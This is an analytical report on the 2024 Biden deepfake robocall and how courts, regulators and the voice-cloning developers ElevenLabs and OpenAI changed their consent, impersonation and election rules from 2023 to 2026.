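Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025. That month, the court refused to dismiss the claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting, according to Free Speech For People (2025), which represented the plaintiffs. The two companies settled in May and acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never responded to the suit.

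In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended judgment for the plaintiffs against Kramer under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. She found that each of the three voters was entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under state law, and tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three had realised that the call was fake and voted anyway, but she found that they were still victims of an unlawful attempt to stop them. Kramer's acquittal did not block the civil claims, which used different laws and needed less proof.

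District judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation in November 2025, The Center Square reported. His order also bans Kramer from running similar calls anywhere in the country. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 in damages or the FCC's fine.

The judgment is a rather weak precedent, although the League called it a critical one. Kramer did not respond, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The magistrate also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which courts disagree. The earlier refusal to dismiss the case carries more weight because Life and Voice Broadcasting had contested the case. In that ruling, the court held that a deepfake robocall could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

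The magistrate rejected the plaintiffs' draft injunction, explaining that an order merely to obey a statute is usually too vague. Someone who faces punishment for breaking an order needs to know which acts it forbids. Developers are free to write broader rules into their contracts, as they do with catch-all clauses, but a user who is told only to follow the law learns little about whether he may clone a senator's voice.

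### What officials asked of developers

The FCC and the courts dealt with the people who made and carried the calls. Other initiatives in early 2024 addressed the companies that supply the tools, and each would affect a usage policy's wording differently.

Twenty companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They included ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI, as well as social networks such as TikTok and X. The accord covers realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate's voice, appearance or actions, or that give voters false information about how to vote. Kramer's call fell into both categories because it imitated Joe Biden's voice and misinformed voters about voting in the primary.

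The signatories promised to assess their models for this risk, work on ways to detect and label such content, and tell the public how they handle it, for instance by publishing policies. The accord was voluntary and did not prescribe any policy wording. It dealt only with elections, so a developer could keep its promises without asking ordinary speakers for consent. The companies had reasons to sign beyond New Hampshire, since more than 40 countries were due to vote that year.

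In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, finalized a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule applies to commercial deception, so it is a poor fit for a political robocall. The FTC also proposed extending it to impersonating individuals, which would cover a scammer who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice.

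The proposal that mattered more to developers would make a company liable for providing goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, somebody would use for unlawful impersonation. The FTC's announcement gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. It left out audio, but the rule would still have covered a voice service. Such a service would have had good reason to ban impersonation in its terms and especially to act on complaints, because a company that ignored repeated reports of fraud could hardly claim not to know about it. This was still a proposal in 2025.

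Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, which its governor signed on 21 March 2024 and which took effect that July. State law already gave people control over commercial uses of their name and likeness. The act extended that control to their voice, including simulations of it. It also lets people sue a company for making available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation.

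The NO FAKES bill would create a similar federal right. Senators introduced it in July 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers in April 2025. The 2025 version would make people liable for distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. It would also cover products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people, and would require online services to remove replicas after a valid complaint. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless passed before then.

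A company could pass one of the two tests for toolmakers and fail the other. A general cloning service that most customers use to copy their own voices would probably pass Tennessee's test, because unauthorised copying is not its main purpose. It might fail the FTC's if it kept serving a customer after learning of a fraud. A consent clause helps under Tennessee's test by showing what the service is for, if the company enforces it. Under the FTC's proposal, a developer would also need a way to receive complaints and link them to accounts.

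## ElevenLabs: from general terms to named voices and elections

When Paul Carpenter copied Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024, ElevenLabs' terms almost certainly forbade it, because users had to have permission from anyone whose voice they uploaded. But the company relied on users' word that they had it. After the robocall, it began blocking the voices of some candidates, and later that year it banned certain election uses even when nobody is deceived.

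### The beta of January 2023

ElevenLabs released a public beta of its voice tools in late January 2023. Users could clone a voice by uploading a one-minute clip, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. People on the message board 4chan soon shared a clip in which the actor Emma Watson's cloned voice read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

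The company responded within days. It stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a tool to detect AI-generated audio and said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content (Love, 2023, *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*). It also said it could trace any audio it had generated to a specific user. It was considering two stricter measures: full identity checks and a manual review of every cloning request.

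Most of these measures help the company identify the user but not find out whether the speaker agreed. Only the manual review would have checked each voice before it was cloned, and ElevenLabs does not seem to have adopted it. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that a year later, cloning required a credit card. Paying by card deters people who want to stay anonymous, but Carpenter said he had spent only $1 on the software.

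### Permission by tick-box

The best evidence for ElevenLabs' terms in 2023 is the undated *Terms and Conditions* of Vair, a British company that resold the service and adapted its terms from ElevenLabs'. Vair's document gives a different address for ElevenLabs from the terms that ElevenLabs updated on 3 February 2024, and it allows minors to use the service with a parent's permission, whereas the February terms set a minimum age of 18. Several passages are otherwise identical, so Vair probably worked from an earlier version of ElevenLabs' terms.

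Vair may have changed some of the wording, but its version contains the ban on tricking or misleading users that Klyman quoted from ElevenLabs' own terms.

Under these terms, users had to tick a box confirming that they had the necessary rights before they could upload a file. For a recording of somebody else, that meant the person's permission to clone and synthesize their voice. Another clause required written consent from every identifiable person in the recording. ElevenLabs did not proactively monitor uploads, according to the terms, which also described no check like Microsoft's comparison of voices.

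The rules on impersonation were separate and narrower. Under one clause, users could not "fraudulently impersonate other people or companies". An entry headed "Deep Fakes" banned "deceptive or misleading voice clones" made without the speaker's explicit consent. Read literally, it covered only clones that were both deceptive and unauthorised. Someone who copied a stranger's voice and clearly labelled the result would not have broken it, though they would already have broken the consent rule by uploading the recording. If an actor let a company pass off her clone as a live reading, she had consented, so only the broader rules against misleading or defrauding people could apply.

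### The rules on the day of the robocall

ElevenLabs's website was more permissive about public figures than its contract. In January 2024, Murphy and colleagues found that the company allowed clones of people such as politicians if the clips "express humor or mockery" and listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody. This is hard to reconcile with the contract, since most satirists don't have a politician's written consent and so could not honestly tick the box. The company probably meant the website guidance as an exception. But in an interview the same month, its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said it would remove audio that impersonated people without permission.

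The journalist Nover wrote in *Hello?*, a column about having his own voice cloned, that before February 2024 ElevenLabs already banned impersonating private figures without their consent, along with anything intended to harm others. The terms support this and, if Vair's version of them is accurate, went further. The consent rule protected every identifiable person, including the president. The ban on harmful use applied regardless of intent. The company considered intent only when choosing a penalty, along with the severity of the harm, the context and the user's record. Nover's distinction between private and public figures may come from the exception for parody.

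Applied to Carpenter's recording, the clauses give different answers:

| Rule in the earlier terms | Did the Biden recording break it? |
|---|---|
| Written consent from every identifiable speaker | Yes, because Biden had not agreed |
| No deceptive clones without explicit consent | Yes, because listeners heard a fake presented as Biden |
| No fraudulent impersonation | Probably, though the terms did not define "fraudulently" and the call did not ask for money |
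| No illegal use | Disputed, since a jury later acquitted Kramer while a civil court found against him |

The website's parody exception did not cover the message either, because nothing in it showed voters that it was a joke. Carpenter said he thought Kramer worked for Biden, but the terms made the user solely responsible for getting the speaker's permission. ElevenLabs could therefore close the account on at least two grounds without deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.

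### Finding and closing the account

An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had suspended the account after tracing the deepfake to its creator. Their report appeared on 27 January, six days after the calls and a week before the company updated its terms. ElevenLabs declined to comment on specific incidents. Later accounts describe the suspension as a ban.

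ElevenLabs' own detection tool gave conflicting results. When Bloomberg's reporters ran a copy of the call through it, the tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. It reported an 84% match for a copy cleaned by Pindrop, the voice-security company that identified the software. Pindrop had removed background noise and silence from that copy, then divided the audio into 155 quarter-second segments and compared it with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems.

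A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum explained that the tool could detect the company's audio only from the raw file. The telephone network had removed some of the information the tool needed. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, concluded from the same tool that the call was probably made with ElevenLabs, so the result depended on which copy of the call was tested. A result of 2% would have badly misled a voter who tested a recording from an answering machine.

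The company also had few people to look for abuse. Staniszewski said that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation, and ElevenLabs announced that its platform had generated more than 100 years (876,000 hours) of audio in the previous 12 months. Five moderators listening full time, at 2,000 hours a year each, would have heard just over 1% of it, so enforcement had to depend on software or complaints.

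Staniszewski estimated that 99% of uses were "in a positive realm", but he didn't explain how he reached that figure. Even if only a small share of 100 years of audio were harmful, it could include many calls like Kramer's.

### Blocking candidates by voice

In February 2024, ElevenLabs banned the cloning of what it called "no-go" voices. Nover reported that the list covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that the company planned to add more languages and elections. The ban applied regardless of what the cloned voice was used to say. The company now tried to enforce the rule itself instead of relying only on users to tick a box.

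A blocked-voice list has to recognise how a person sounds, because a user can give the uploaded file any name. One common way to do this uses speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a voice. The service stores an embedding rₖ for each blocked person k and calculates another, u, from the new upload. If both have length one, their similarity is u · rₖ, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The service refuses the upload when

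max over k of (u · rₖ) ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the company chooses. A low threshold blocks innocent people who happen to sound like a candidate, while a high one lets through some recordings of the candidate.

Adding names makes this worse. Suppose that each comparison has probability f of wrongly matching an unrelated speaker, and that the errors are independent. With N people on the list, the chance of wrongly refusing that speaker is

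1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in 10,000, a list of ten people would wrongly block about 0.1% of ordinary users, and a list of 5,000 would wrongly block about 39%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of ElevenLabs' system, but they show why a company can't simply add every mayor and member of parliament. To do that, it would need a more accurate comparison or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold would miss more of the people on the list.

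Journalists still managed to clone Biden's voice after the block came in, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

Even if the list had worked perfectly, it would not have blocked the other fakes of that period. Michal Šimečka led a party in Slovakia, which was not one of the two countries the list covered. Sadiq Khan was a mayor, and the school principal in Maryland was not a politician. Senator Lindsey Graham, whose voice Carpenter said he had previously copied for Kramer, was not running for president in 2024.

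The company also has to decide who counts as a candidate and for how long. British voters elect members of parliament, and no one formally stands for prime minister, so ElevenLabs presumably had to choose which party leaders to include. Biden left the presidential race in July 2024 but remained president until the following January. A list limited to current candidates would have dropped him while a fake of his voice could still do a lot of damage.

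Blocking a voice can also prevent uses that the speaker wants. Nover mentions that AI helped Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, deliver a campaign address from prison. Pakistan was not on ElevenLabs' initial list, but the company intended to extend the list, and a block that applies regardless of the speaker's wishes would stop such an address. Microsoft had accepted the same drawback in 2021 when it banned politicians' voices even with their consent.

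For everybody else, the tick-box remained the main protection. ElevenLabs had a stronger check for some clones, which required users to speak phrases aloud when they uploaded recordings of their voice. This protects people whether or not they are famous, because an impostor has to sound like them on demand. But 404 Media reported that a $1-a-month account could still produce an instant clone from about a minute of anyone's speech. Neither the list nor, apparently, the spoken check would have applied to a scammer copying a grandson's voice.

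### A separate policy and its election clauses

ElevenLabs scheduled new terms to replace its February ones on 31 May 2024. By 23 July, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, referred users to a separate Prohibited Use Policy. That policy applied to all the company's services and to any audio users downloaded and took elsewhere. In April, Klyman had still found ElevenLabs' restrictions in its general terms, so the company probably introduced the separate policy with the new terms at the end of May.

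Klyman had also found no explicit ban on political content, but ElevenLabs added one in 2024. Plushcap, a site that tracks technology companies' blogs, has an automated summary of ElevenLabs' post about that year's elections. According to the summary, the revised policy prohibited political campaigning, impersonation of candidates, and voter suppression or other disruption of elections.

These bans cover different acts. Kramer's script would have violated the rule on voter suppression even in a stock voice, because it told people not to vote in the primary. The ban on impersonating candidates would have covered the Biden voice even if the script had given correct information. The ban on campaigning seems to apply even when nobody is deceived, such as when a candidate asks for votes using an approved and clearly labelled clone of her own voice.

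The summary also mentions user screening, automated moderation, human reviewers and cooperation with outside threat-intelligence teams. Under its earlier terms, by contrast, the company did not proactively monitor uploads. ElevenLabs still promised very little in its contracts. In July 2024, it said it did not undertake to review all content. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2025), dated 4 August, expressly disclaimed any duty to monitor or review content. The company is free to screen every upload, but someone whose voice is cloned anyway can't point to a contractual promise that it would.

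### How the impersonation clause changed

LANDR, a music company in Montreal, published a *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* in January 2026 that probably shows how ElevenLabs had reworded its impersonation clause by then. The policy bans evading a "Voice CAPTCHA", a name also used for ElevenLabs' spoken check. It defines a "Government Entity" in much the same words as ElevenLabs does, and under its election heading, it lists the same uses as the summary of ElevenLabs' 2024 post. The wording of ElevenLabs' clause remains an inference, because LANDR may have changed other parts or both companies may have used a common template.

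LANDR's clause forbids intentionally replicating another person's voice in any of these ways:

- without consent or a legal right
- in a way that harasses or harms the person
- in a manner meant to deceive others about whether AI generated the voice

A clone breaks the rule if it meets any one of these conditions, whereas the "Deep Fakes" entry in the earlier terms required both deception and a lack of consent. Under LANDR's version, a labelled copy of a stranger's voice is a violation because the speaker did not agree, and an approved clone is a violation if the user passes it off as a live recording. The words "legal right" may leave some room for parody where the law protects it.

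The clause is stricter for politicians and bans impersonating candidates and elected officials "regardless of whether authorization was obtained". This covers officials who are not running for office, so it would include the senators and mayors whom the first blocked-voice list left out. LANDR also bans unauthorised robocalls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. If ElevenLabs' policy had contained the same clauses, Kramer's call would have broken at least four of them, although the 2023 consent rule would already have been enough to prohibit it.

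### The policy dated 9 October 2026

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) begins with provisions that apply to every category of prohibited use. The policy covers people who use the service through a reseller or another company's app, as well as versions that run on a customer's own equipment.

Attempting to violate the policy is now itself a violation. This matters most for blocked voices. If the policy banned only making or using a clone, a user whose upload was rejected would arguably have done nothing wrong and could keep trying. The new rule lets ElevenLabs close the account after the first rejected upload. It could also apply to a journalist who tests the block to report that it fails. The company promises to consider the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances, which should help the journalist, but the general provisions contain no exemption for testing.

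The policy also describes its categories and examples as "not exhaustive". It says some uses may carry heightened legal, regulatory or safety risks even if the policy does not expressly address them. ElevenLabs may restrict these uses, or require prior approval or extra safeguards for them, where "reasonably necessary".

ElevenLabs may act against people who violate its policy and, separately, against people who use its services "in ways that create a risk of harm". Because this catch-all clause is based on risk instead of law, the company can act against a new kind of fake before a legislature does, and without fitting it into an existing category.

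Users can't tell from this provision which projects need approval, because it doesn't define heightened risk and contains no instruction to apply before starting. A documentary maker who has a family's permission to recreate a dead politician's voice may not learn that ElevenLabs wants approval until it has restricted her project. Microsoft's system is slower for ordinary customers, since all of them have to apply for a custom voice, but they know whether they're approved before they pay an actor.

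Government bodies are the only group that always needs written approval from ElevenLabs in advance. The approval covers only the services and uses that the company specifies. A ministry that wanted to use a clone of its minister's voice for public announcements would need this approval even if the minister agreed.

The rule on the speaker's permission is in the main contract, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which has the same date as the policy. It describes a voice model as one that sounds like the user or like "a voice you are authorized to share with us". The European terms of 2024 and 2025 used almost the same words. This wording is less explicit than the earlier requirement of written permission to clone and synthesize a voice, because permission to share a recording does not obviously include permission to make a synthetic copy.

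Another clause partly fills that gap. Users must hold all the rights they need to give ElevenLabs a perpetual, irrevocable licence to the content, including the right to reproduce and modify a voice. So a speaker who lets someone else upload her voice has to agree to more than its use in one audiobook or advert, and the user has no obvious reason to tell her this.

| Version | What it forbade | Speaker's permission | Did the use have to be deceptive? |
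|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier terms, probably 2023 | Unauthorised uploads, fraudulent impersonation and deceptive clones | Required in writing | No for uploads, yes for the impersonation clauses |
| Blocked-voice list, February 2024 | Clones of certain US and UK candidates | No exception reported | No |
| Election clauses, 2024 | Campaigning, impersonating candidates and suppressing votes | Makes no difference to the campaigning ban | No for campaigning |
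| Terms and policy of 9 October 2026 | Using a voice without authority, and attempts to break the policy | User needs authority to share the voice | No for unauthorised voices |

### Complaining about a copied voice

Under the earlier terms, people could report abuse by email or through the help site, but they had to include a link to the content. ElevenLabs would then check whether its service had produced the audio. If the content was harmful or broke the terms, the company could delete it, caution or ban the user, and report any crime to the authorities. This process suited clips posted on social media, but someone who had heard a fake over the phone had no link to send, and the company's detection tool might not have recognised a recording of the call.

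The 2026 policy has a separate form for people who believe ElevenLabs' services have used their voice without their consent. Under the policy, they do not have to show that anyone was fooled, because the complaint is about consent. They need this form because the terms let only users delete voice models through their accounts, and the person whose voice was copied may not have an account.

Under the policy, the company may remove content, restrict or close accounts, and report cases to law enforcement, but it does not promise to remove the clone and sets no deadline for a reply. Vair's version of the earlier terms also stated that outsiders had no legal rights under them, so a speaker could report a breach but could not enforce the contract herself.

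The rights of accused users have changed more than once. The earlier terms gave them seven days to appeal. In July 2024, ElevenLabs promised to explain account closures to European users and to restore access if they gave valid reasons. The August 2025 terms replaced this with the company's "sole determination". The 2026 policy restores a general right to appeal enforcement decisions, with no stated deadline. It leaves unclear whether a speaker can appeal when ElevenLabs refuses to act on her complaint.

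ElevenLabs publishes no enforcement figures in the policy. Without knowing how many voice complaints the company receives, how many it upholds and how long it takes to remove a clone, outsiders can't tell whether the form works any better than the old email address.

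## OpenAI: from simulated persons to voice and likeness

OpenAI banned impersonation in its usage policy on 10 January 2024, eleven days before the New Hampshire robocall, and it had restricted products that simulate real people since February 2023. It had its own voice-cloning model by late 2022 but kept it from the public, while ElevenLabs let anyone with a credit card clone a voice. For several years, OpenAI's decisions about access probably did more to prevent cloning than its written rules.

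### Consent or a label in 2023

On 15 February 2023, OpenAI merged its separate policies on use cases and content into one usage policy. The new policy required products that "simulate another person" to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots that depicted historical public figures needed neither. This wording comes from a copy on an unrelated website. The copy's list of earlier revisions matches the one OpenAI still publishes almost word for word, so its text and date are probably right.

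The rule accepted a label in place of consent, so it gave the person being copied very little control. A company could sell a talking imitation of an actor who had refused permission, as long as it labelled the imitation. If the actor had agreed, the company didn't need that label. Another rule required chatbots and other automated systems to disclose that they were AI, but a finished audiobook in the actor's cloned voice is hardly an automated system, so its listeners might never have learned that the voice was synthetic.

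The word "products" fits an app built on OpenAI's models better than a single recording. Someone who made one fake message from a candidate would more clearly have broken the catch-all clause on "fraudulent or deceptive activity" and the ban on political campaigning. OpenAI probably had text imitations in mind, since the exception for historical figures mentions only chatbots, and ChatGPT could not speak until September 2023.

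OpenAI had recently given up its best opportunity to check for consent before an app launched. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval of their apps, and in November it stopped making them register the apps. It relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. By the time the rule on simulated people appeared, OpenAI would normally find a violation only once the product was running. It could then ask for changes, or suspend the account if the violations were repeated or serious.

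In its business terms that November, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from violating "any third party's rights". This clause gave people further protection only where the law gives them control over commercial uses of their voice. There, a customer could break it even with a correctly labelled clone.

### The rewrite of 10 January 2024

Bai (2024) recorded the next major revision in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a report for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI had reorganised its prohibitions into three lists: one for everybody, one for people who build on its models, and one for people who offer customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in its store.

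The new policy prohibited impersonating another individual or organisation "without consent or legal right". OpenAI restated this wording in March 2024. Its list of revisions shows no change to the policy between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025, so the wording dates from before the robocall unless the list is incomplete. Lunar AI (2024), a different company, used the same words in a policy that has the same effective date and seems to be adapted from OpenAI's. In Lunar AI's policy, the clause is an example of "intentionally deceiving or misleading others".

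The rewrite extended the rule to anyone who used OpenAI's services, including someone who made a single recording. It also protected organisations, so it covered a fake call from a bank or an election office.

In another respect, the rule became narrower. Under the 2023 version, an unlabelled product simulating a living person needed consent even if nobody mistook it for the person. The later rule covered impersonation, which normally means passing oneself off as someone else, and the heading in Lunar AI's version supports that reading. A company that built an obviously artificial double of a singer would probably no longer have needed her consent or the label. The exception for chatbots of historical figures also disappeared, though the phrase "legal right" may still have allowed many of them.

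The robocall can't have caused the policy change, which came before it. The Slovak and London audio fakes of autumn 2023 could have influenced the change, but OpenAI gave other reasons. According to The Independent, the company said it wanted to make the policy more readable and add guidance for specific services. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes spokesperson Niko Felix as saying that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply" now that everyday users could build GPTs. Both articles focused on the removal of an explicit ban on military uses.

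### Voice Engine and its partners

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested the prototype internally on public and private voice samples. OpenAI said it used the results only for testing and did not train its products' models on them. It did not say whether the people in the public samples had consented.

OpenAI began demonstrating the model to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies that September and offered the preset voices to developers two months later. Willison (2024), a programmer who had built a tool with those presets, wrote that he was surprised to learn how short the samples behind them were.

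OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with a few partner organisations in late 2023. It announced these tests on 29 March 2024 and said it would not release the model widely for now. Edwards (2024) reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet* that the company had planned a pilot programme that developers could sign up for, then scaled it back after thinking further about the ethics.

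The robocall came after the private tests began and before this decision, and may well have contributed to the decision. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes the risks as "especially top of mind in an election year" but does not mention the call. OpenAI had limited Voice Engine to preset voices since September 2023, citing new risks, so its caution predates the call.

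Besides the terms on impersonation, the speaker's consent and disclosure to listeners, the partners agreed not to build ways for individual users to create their own voices. This fourth condition made the others easier to keep, because a partner can talk to each of a handful of speakers but not to thousands of strangers who upload clips. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace its origin and monitored how partners used the model.

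Some partners needed voices other than the user's own. Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, offered non-verbal users a choice of natural-sounding voices in several languages. A person who has never spoken has no recording to clone, so someone else has to supply the sample and agree to its use.

In a hospital programme at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan health system, three doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a vascular brain tumour. The model needed so little speech that the doctors, Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos, could use audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

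Her case shows why a general ban on old recordings would be harmful. Microsoft's rule against existing recordings in its personal voice feature makes impersonation harder, but it would also have excluded the only audio of her earlier speech. Her doctors could talk to her and explain the procedure, which establishes informed consent better than anything a website can do with an uploaded file.

### Two safeguards for a wide release

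OpenAI said any broad release of synthetic voice technology should include a check that the original speaker is "knowingly adding their voice" and a blocked-voice list to prevent the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Microsoft already compared a spoken consent statement with the training audio, and ElevenLabs had started blocking some candidates' voices the month before.

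The two work best together. OpenAI did not publish a method, but speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent voices, show how the checks could fit together. Let c be the embedding of the consent recording, s that of the sample and rₖ that of blocked person k, all scaled to length one. The service would create the voice only if

c · s ≥ t₁ and max over k of (s · rₖ) < t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are thresholds the service chooses. The comparison between c and s has the same weakness as Microsoft's check, since a skilled impressionist passes it. But the better the impression of a president, the closer s gets to the president's entry on the blocked-voice list. The gap is for ordinary people, who aren't on the list, so an impressionist who imitates a neighbour could pass both checks.

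In the same announcement, OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access because cloning had made it unsafe. A clone that can fool a bank might also fool a consent check, so this warning is a good reason not to rely on voice matching alone.

### Sky, a resemblance without a clone

In May 2024, the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded like her. OpenAI paused the voice. When OpenAI later released new speech models, VentureBeat brought up the episode, writing that the company's voice models had "gotten it into trouble before".

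OpenAI said in June that all of ChatGPT's original voices came from real people. It had selected them in a process that began in May 2023 and involved professional voice actors, talent agencies and casting directors. If that is accurate, Sky was a copy of a hired actor's voice, made with her agreement, and not a clone of Johansson's.

A consent clause can't settle a dispute like this, because the person who recorded the voice had agreed to its use and the objection came from someone else. Requiring a recorded statement of consent wouldn't have helped, since the speaker could have provided one. The usage policy couldn't settle it either, because it governs what users do, and OpenAI had chosen this voice itself.

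Of the measures OpenAI had proposed in March, only the blocked-voice list deals with resemblance. It would reject a voice for being too close to a famous one, whatever the source of the sample. That protects Johansson, but an actor who happens to sound like her could lose work. OpenAI never specified how similar was "too similar", which matters more to voice actors than anything else about the list.

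### The likeness clause of October 2025

After a smaller revision in January 2025, OpenAI introduced a single policy for all its products, effective 29 October 2025. Under a heading about privacy, it prohibits using a person's likeness, including their "photorealistic image or voice", without permission in ways that "could confuse authenticity". It lists impersonation separately, under fraud and scams, and no longer includes the qualifier "without consent or legal right".

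A use breaks the likeness clause only if the person has not agreed to it and the result could confuse people about whether it is authentic. The user's intentions don't matter, which makes the clause easier to apply than a ban on deliberate deception. Someone who posts a convincing clone of a colleague's voice without permission breaks the clause even if he expected everyone to recognize it as a joke.

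| Use of a cloned voice | February 2023 | January 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly labelled product imitating a singer who refused | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A realistic, unlabelled clone made without consent as a joke | Banned if it was a product | Unclear, because nobody may have meant to deceive | Banned if it could confuse people |
| An approved clone passed off as a live reading | Banned only as deceptive activity | Outside the impersonation clause because the speaker agreed | Outside the likeness clause, but banned as deceit |
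| A fake message from a candidate telling people not to vote | Banned as deceptive activity | Banned as impersonation | Banned under several clauses |

OpenAI filed the likeness clause under privacy, but the clause protects the speaker only when the audience might be misled. The singer in the first row has no grounds for complaint under the policy if the label is clear enough. ElevenLabs' consent rule was stricter in this respect, because an unauthorised upload broke it even if nobody was fooled.

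Removing the words "legal right" could affect satire. In 2024, a comedian could have relied on those words if his realistic imitation was lawful. Under the 2025 wording, he has to make sure the audience won't mistake the imitation for the real thing, even if the law doesn't require this.

OpenAI kept both clauses unchanged in the version effective 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) lists changes on training other models, young people, high-stakes decisions, national security and companies that resell access, but none on voices. The policy also still bans "unsolicited safety testing". A journalist would therefore need permission before trying to clone a politician's voice to see whether OpenAI would stop her.

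### Sora 2 and the joint statement

The likeness clause could be mistaken for a response to a dispute over Sora 2, the video generator that OpenAI launched that autumn. Users were making realistic videos of famous people, living and dead. One showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store. Others showed Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, with Michael Jackson and with Ronald McDonald. Cranston took his concerns to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

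OpenAI paused videos of King, and on 20 October it announced stronger protections, as SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025) reported. OpenAI's joint statement with Hollywood representatives promised better guardrails on voice and likeness for people who had not opted in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. Cranston thanked OpenAI for "its policy and for improving its guardrails".

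The new policy took effect nine days after the joint statement, but OpenAI had already published the wording. A copy printed from its website on 3 October 2025, 17 days before the statement, contains the clause on photorealistic images and voices and the effective date of 29 October. A second copy, printed on 7 November, contains the same clause, so OpenAI did not rewrite it in response to the statement.

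OpenAI's rules on video had also required consent before, in some cases. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images or videos of a real person without explicit consent. It banned using newly created ones to impersonate, harass or intimidate people. A silly but harmless new video of an actor could fall outside both rules, because the user wasn't editing an existing video or necessarily impersonating anyone.

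OpenAI promised more in the joint statement than in its usage policy, saying that all artists, performers and individuals would "have the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". Hardly anyone would take a video of Cranston with Ronald McDonald for a real event, so its maker may not have broken the likeness clause. The promised guardrails would still block the video unless Cranston had opted in, so OpenAI committed itself to blocking some content that its users were arguably free to attempt.

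The policy is less clear about the dead, who can't opt in, because it doesn't specify who may consent for them. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but, according to Biometric Update, accepted that estates should have a say. In 2023, OpenAI had exempted chatbots of historical figures from its consent and labelling rule. Bernice King, Martin Luther King's daughter, asked people on social media to stop making videos of him.

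### Custom voices from a recording

Voice Engine's successor for business customers is a feature called Custom Voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access in December 2025, though OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still directed interested developers to the sales team. (GPT-Live is OpenAI's conversational voice model, and the API is the interface through which developers use its models.)

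An approved customer has to supply two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed phrase, available in 16 languages, declaring that they are "the owner of this voice" and consent to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model". If the speaker departs from the script, the upload fails. The other is the sample the model will copy. OpenAI's service rejects the request if the two speakers don't match.

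OpenAI recommended this verification in 2024. Unlike Microsoft's statement, in which speakers said only that they were aware of the cloning, the phrase contains an agreement. But it names neither the speaker nor the company that will use the voice. If an actor records it for a children's publisher, a debt collector who gets hold of the file could present it as consent, because nothing in the phrase shows that the actor agreed to a different use.

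The consent phrase, like Microsoft's statement, is public and fixed, and customers upload it as a file. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a blocked-voice list, though OpenAI may have one it doesn't advertise. The published protections are the consent phrase, the matching and the sales team's decision about who gets access.

The limits on samples do little to protect speakers. A sample can last up to 60 seconds, up from 30 in what appears to be an earlier version of OpenAI's guide. For GPT-Live, it must contain at least five seconds of actual speech. These limits seem to be meant for quality and convenience, since Voice Engine could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio.

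The limit of 20 recorded voices per organisation is more useful because it lets a company give its support line and a few characters their own voices, but not offer cloning to thousands of app users. In practice, this continues the rule that stopped Voice Engine's partners from letting individuals create their own voices.

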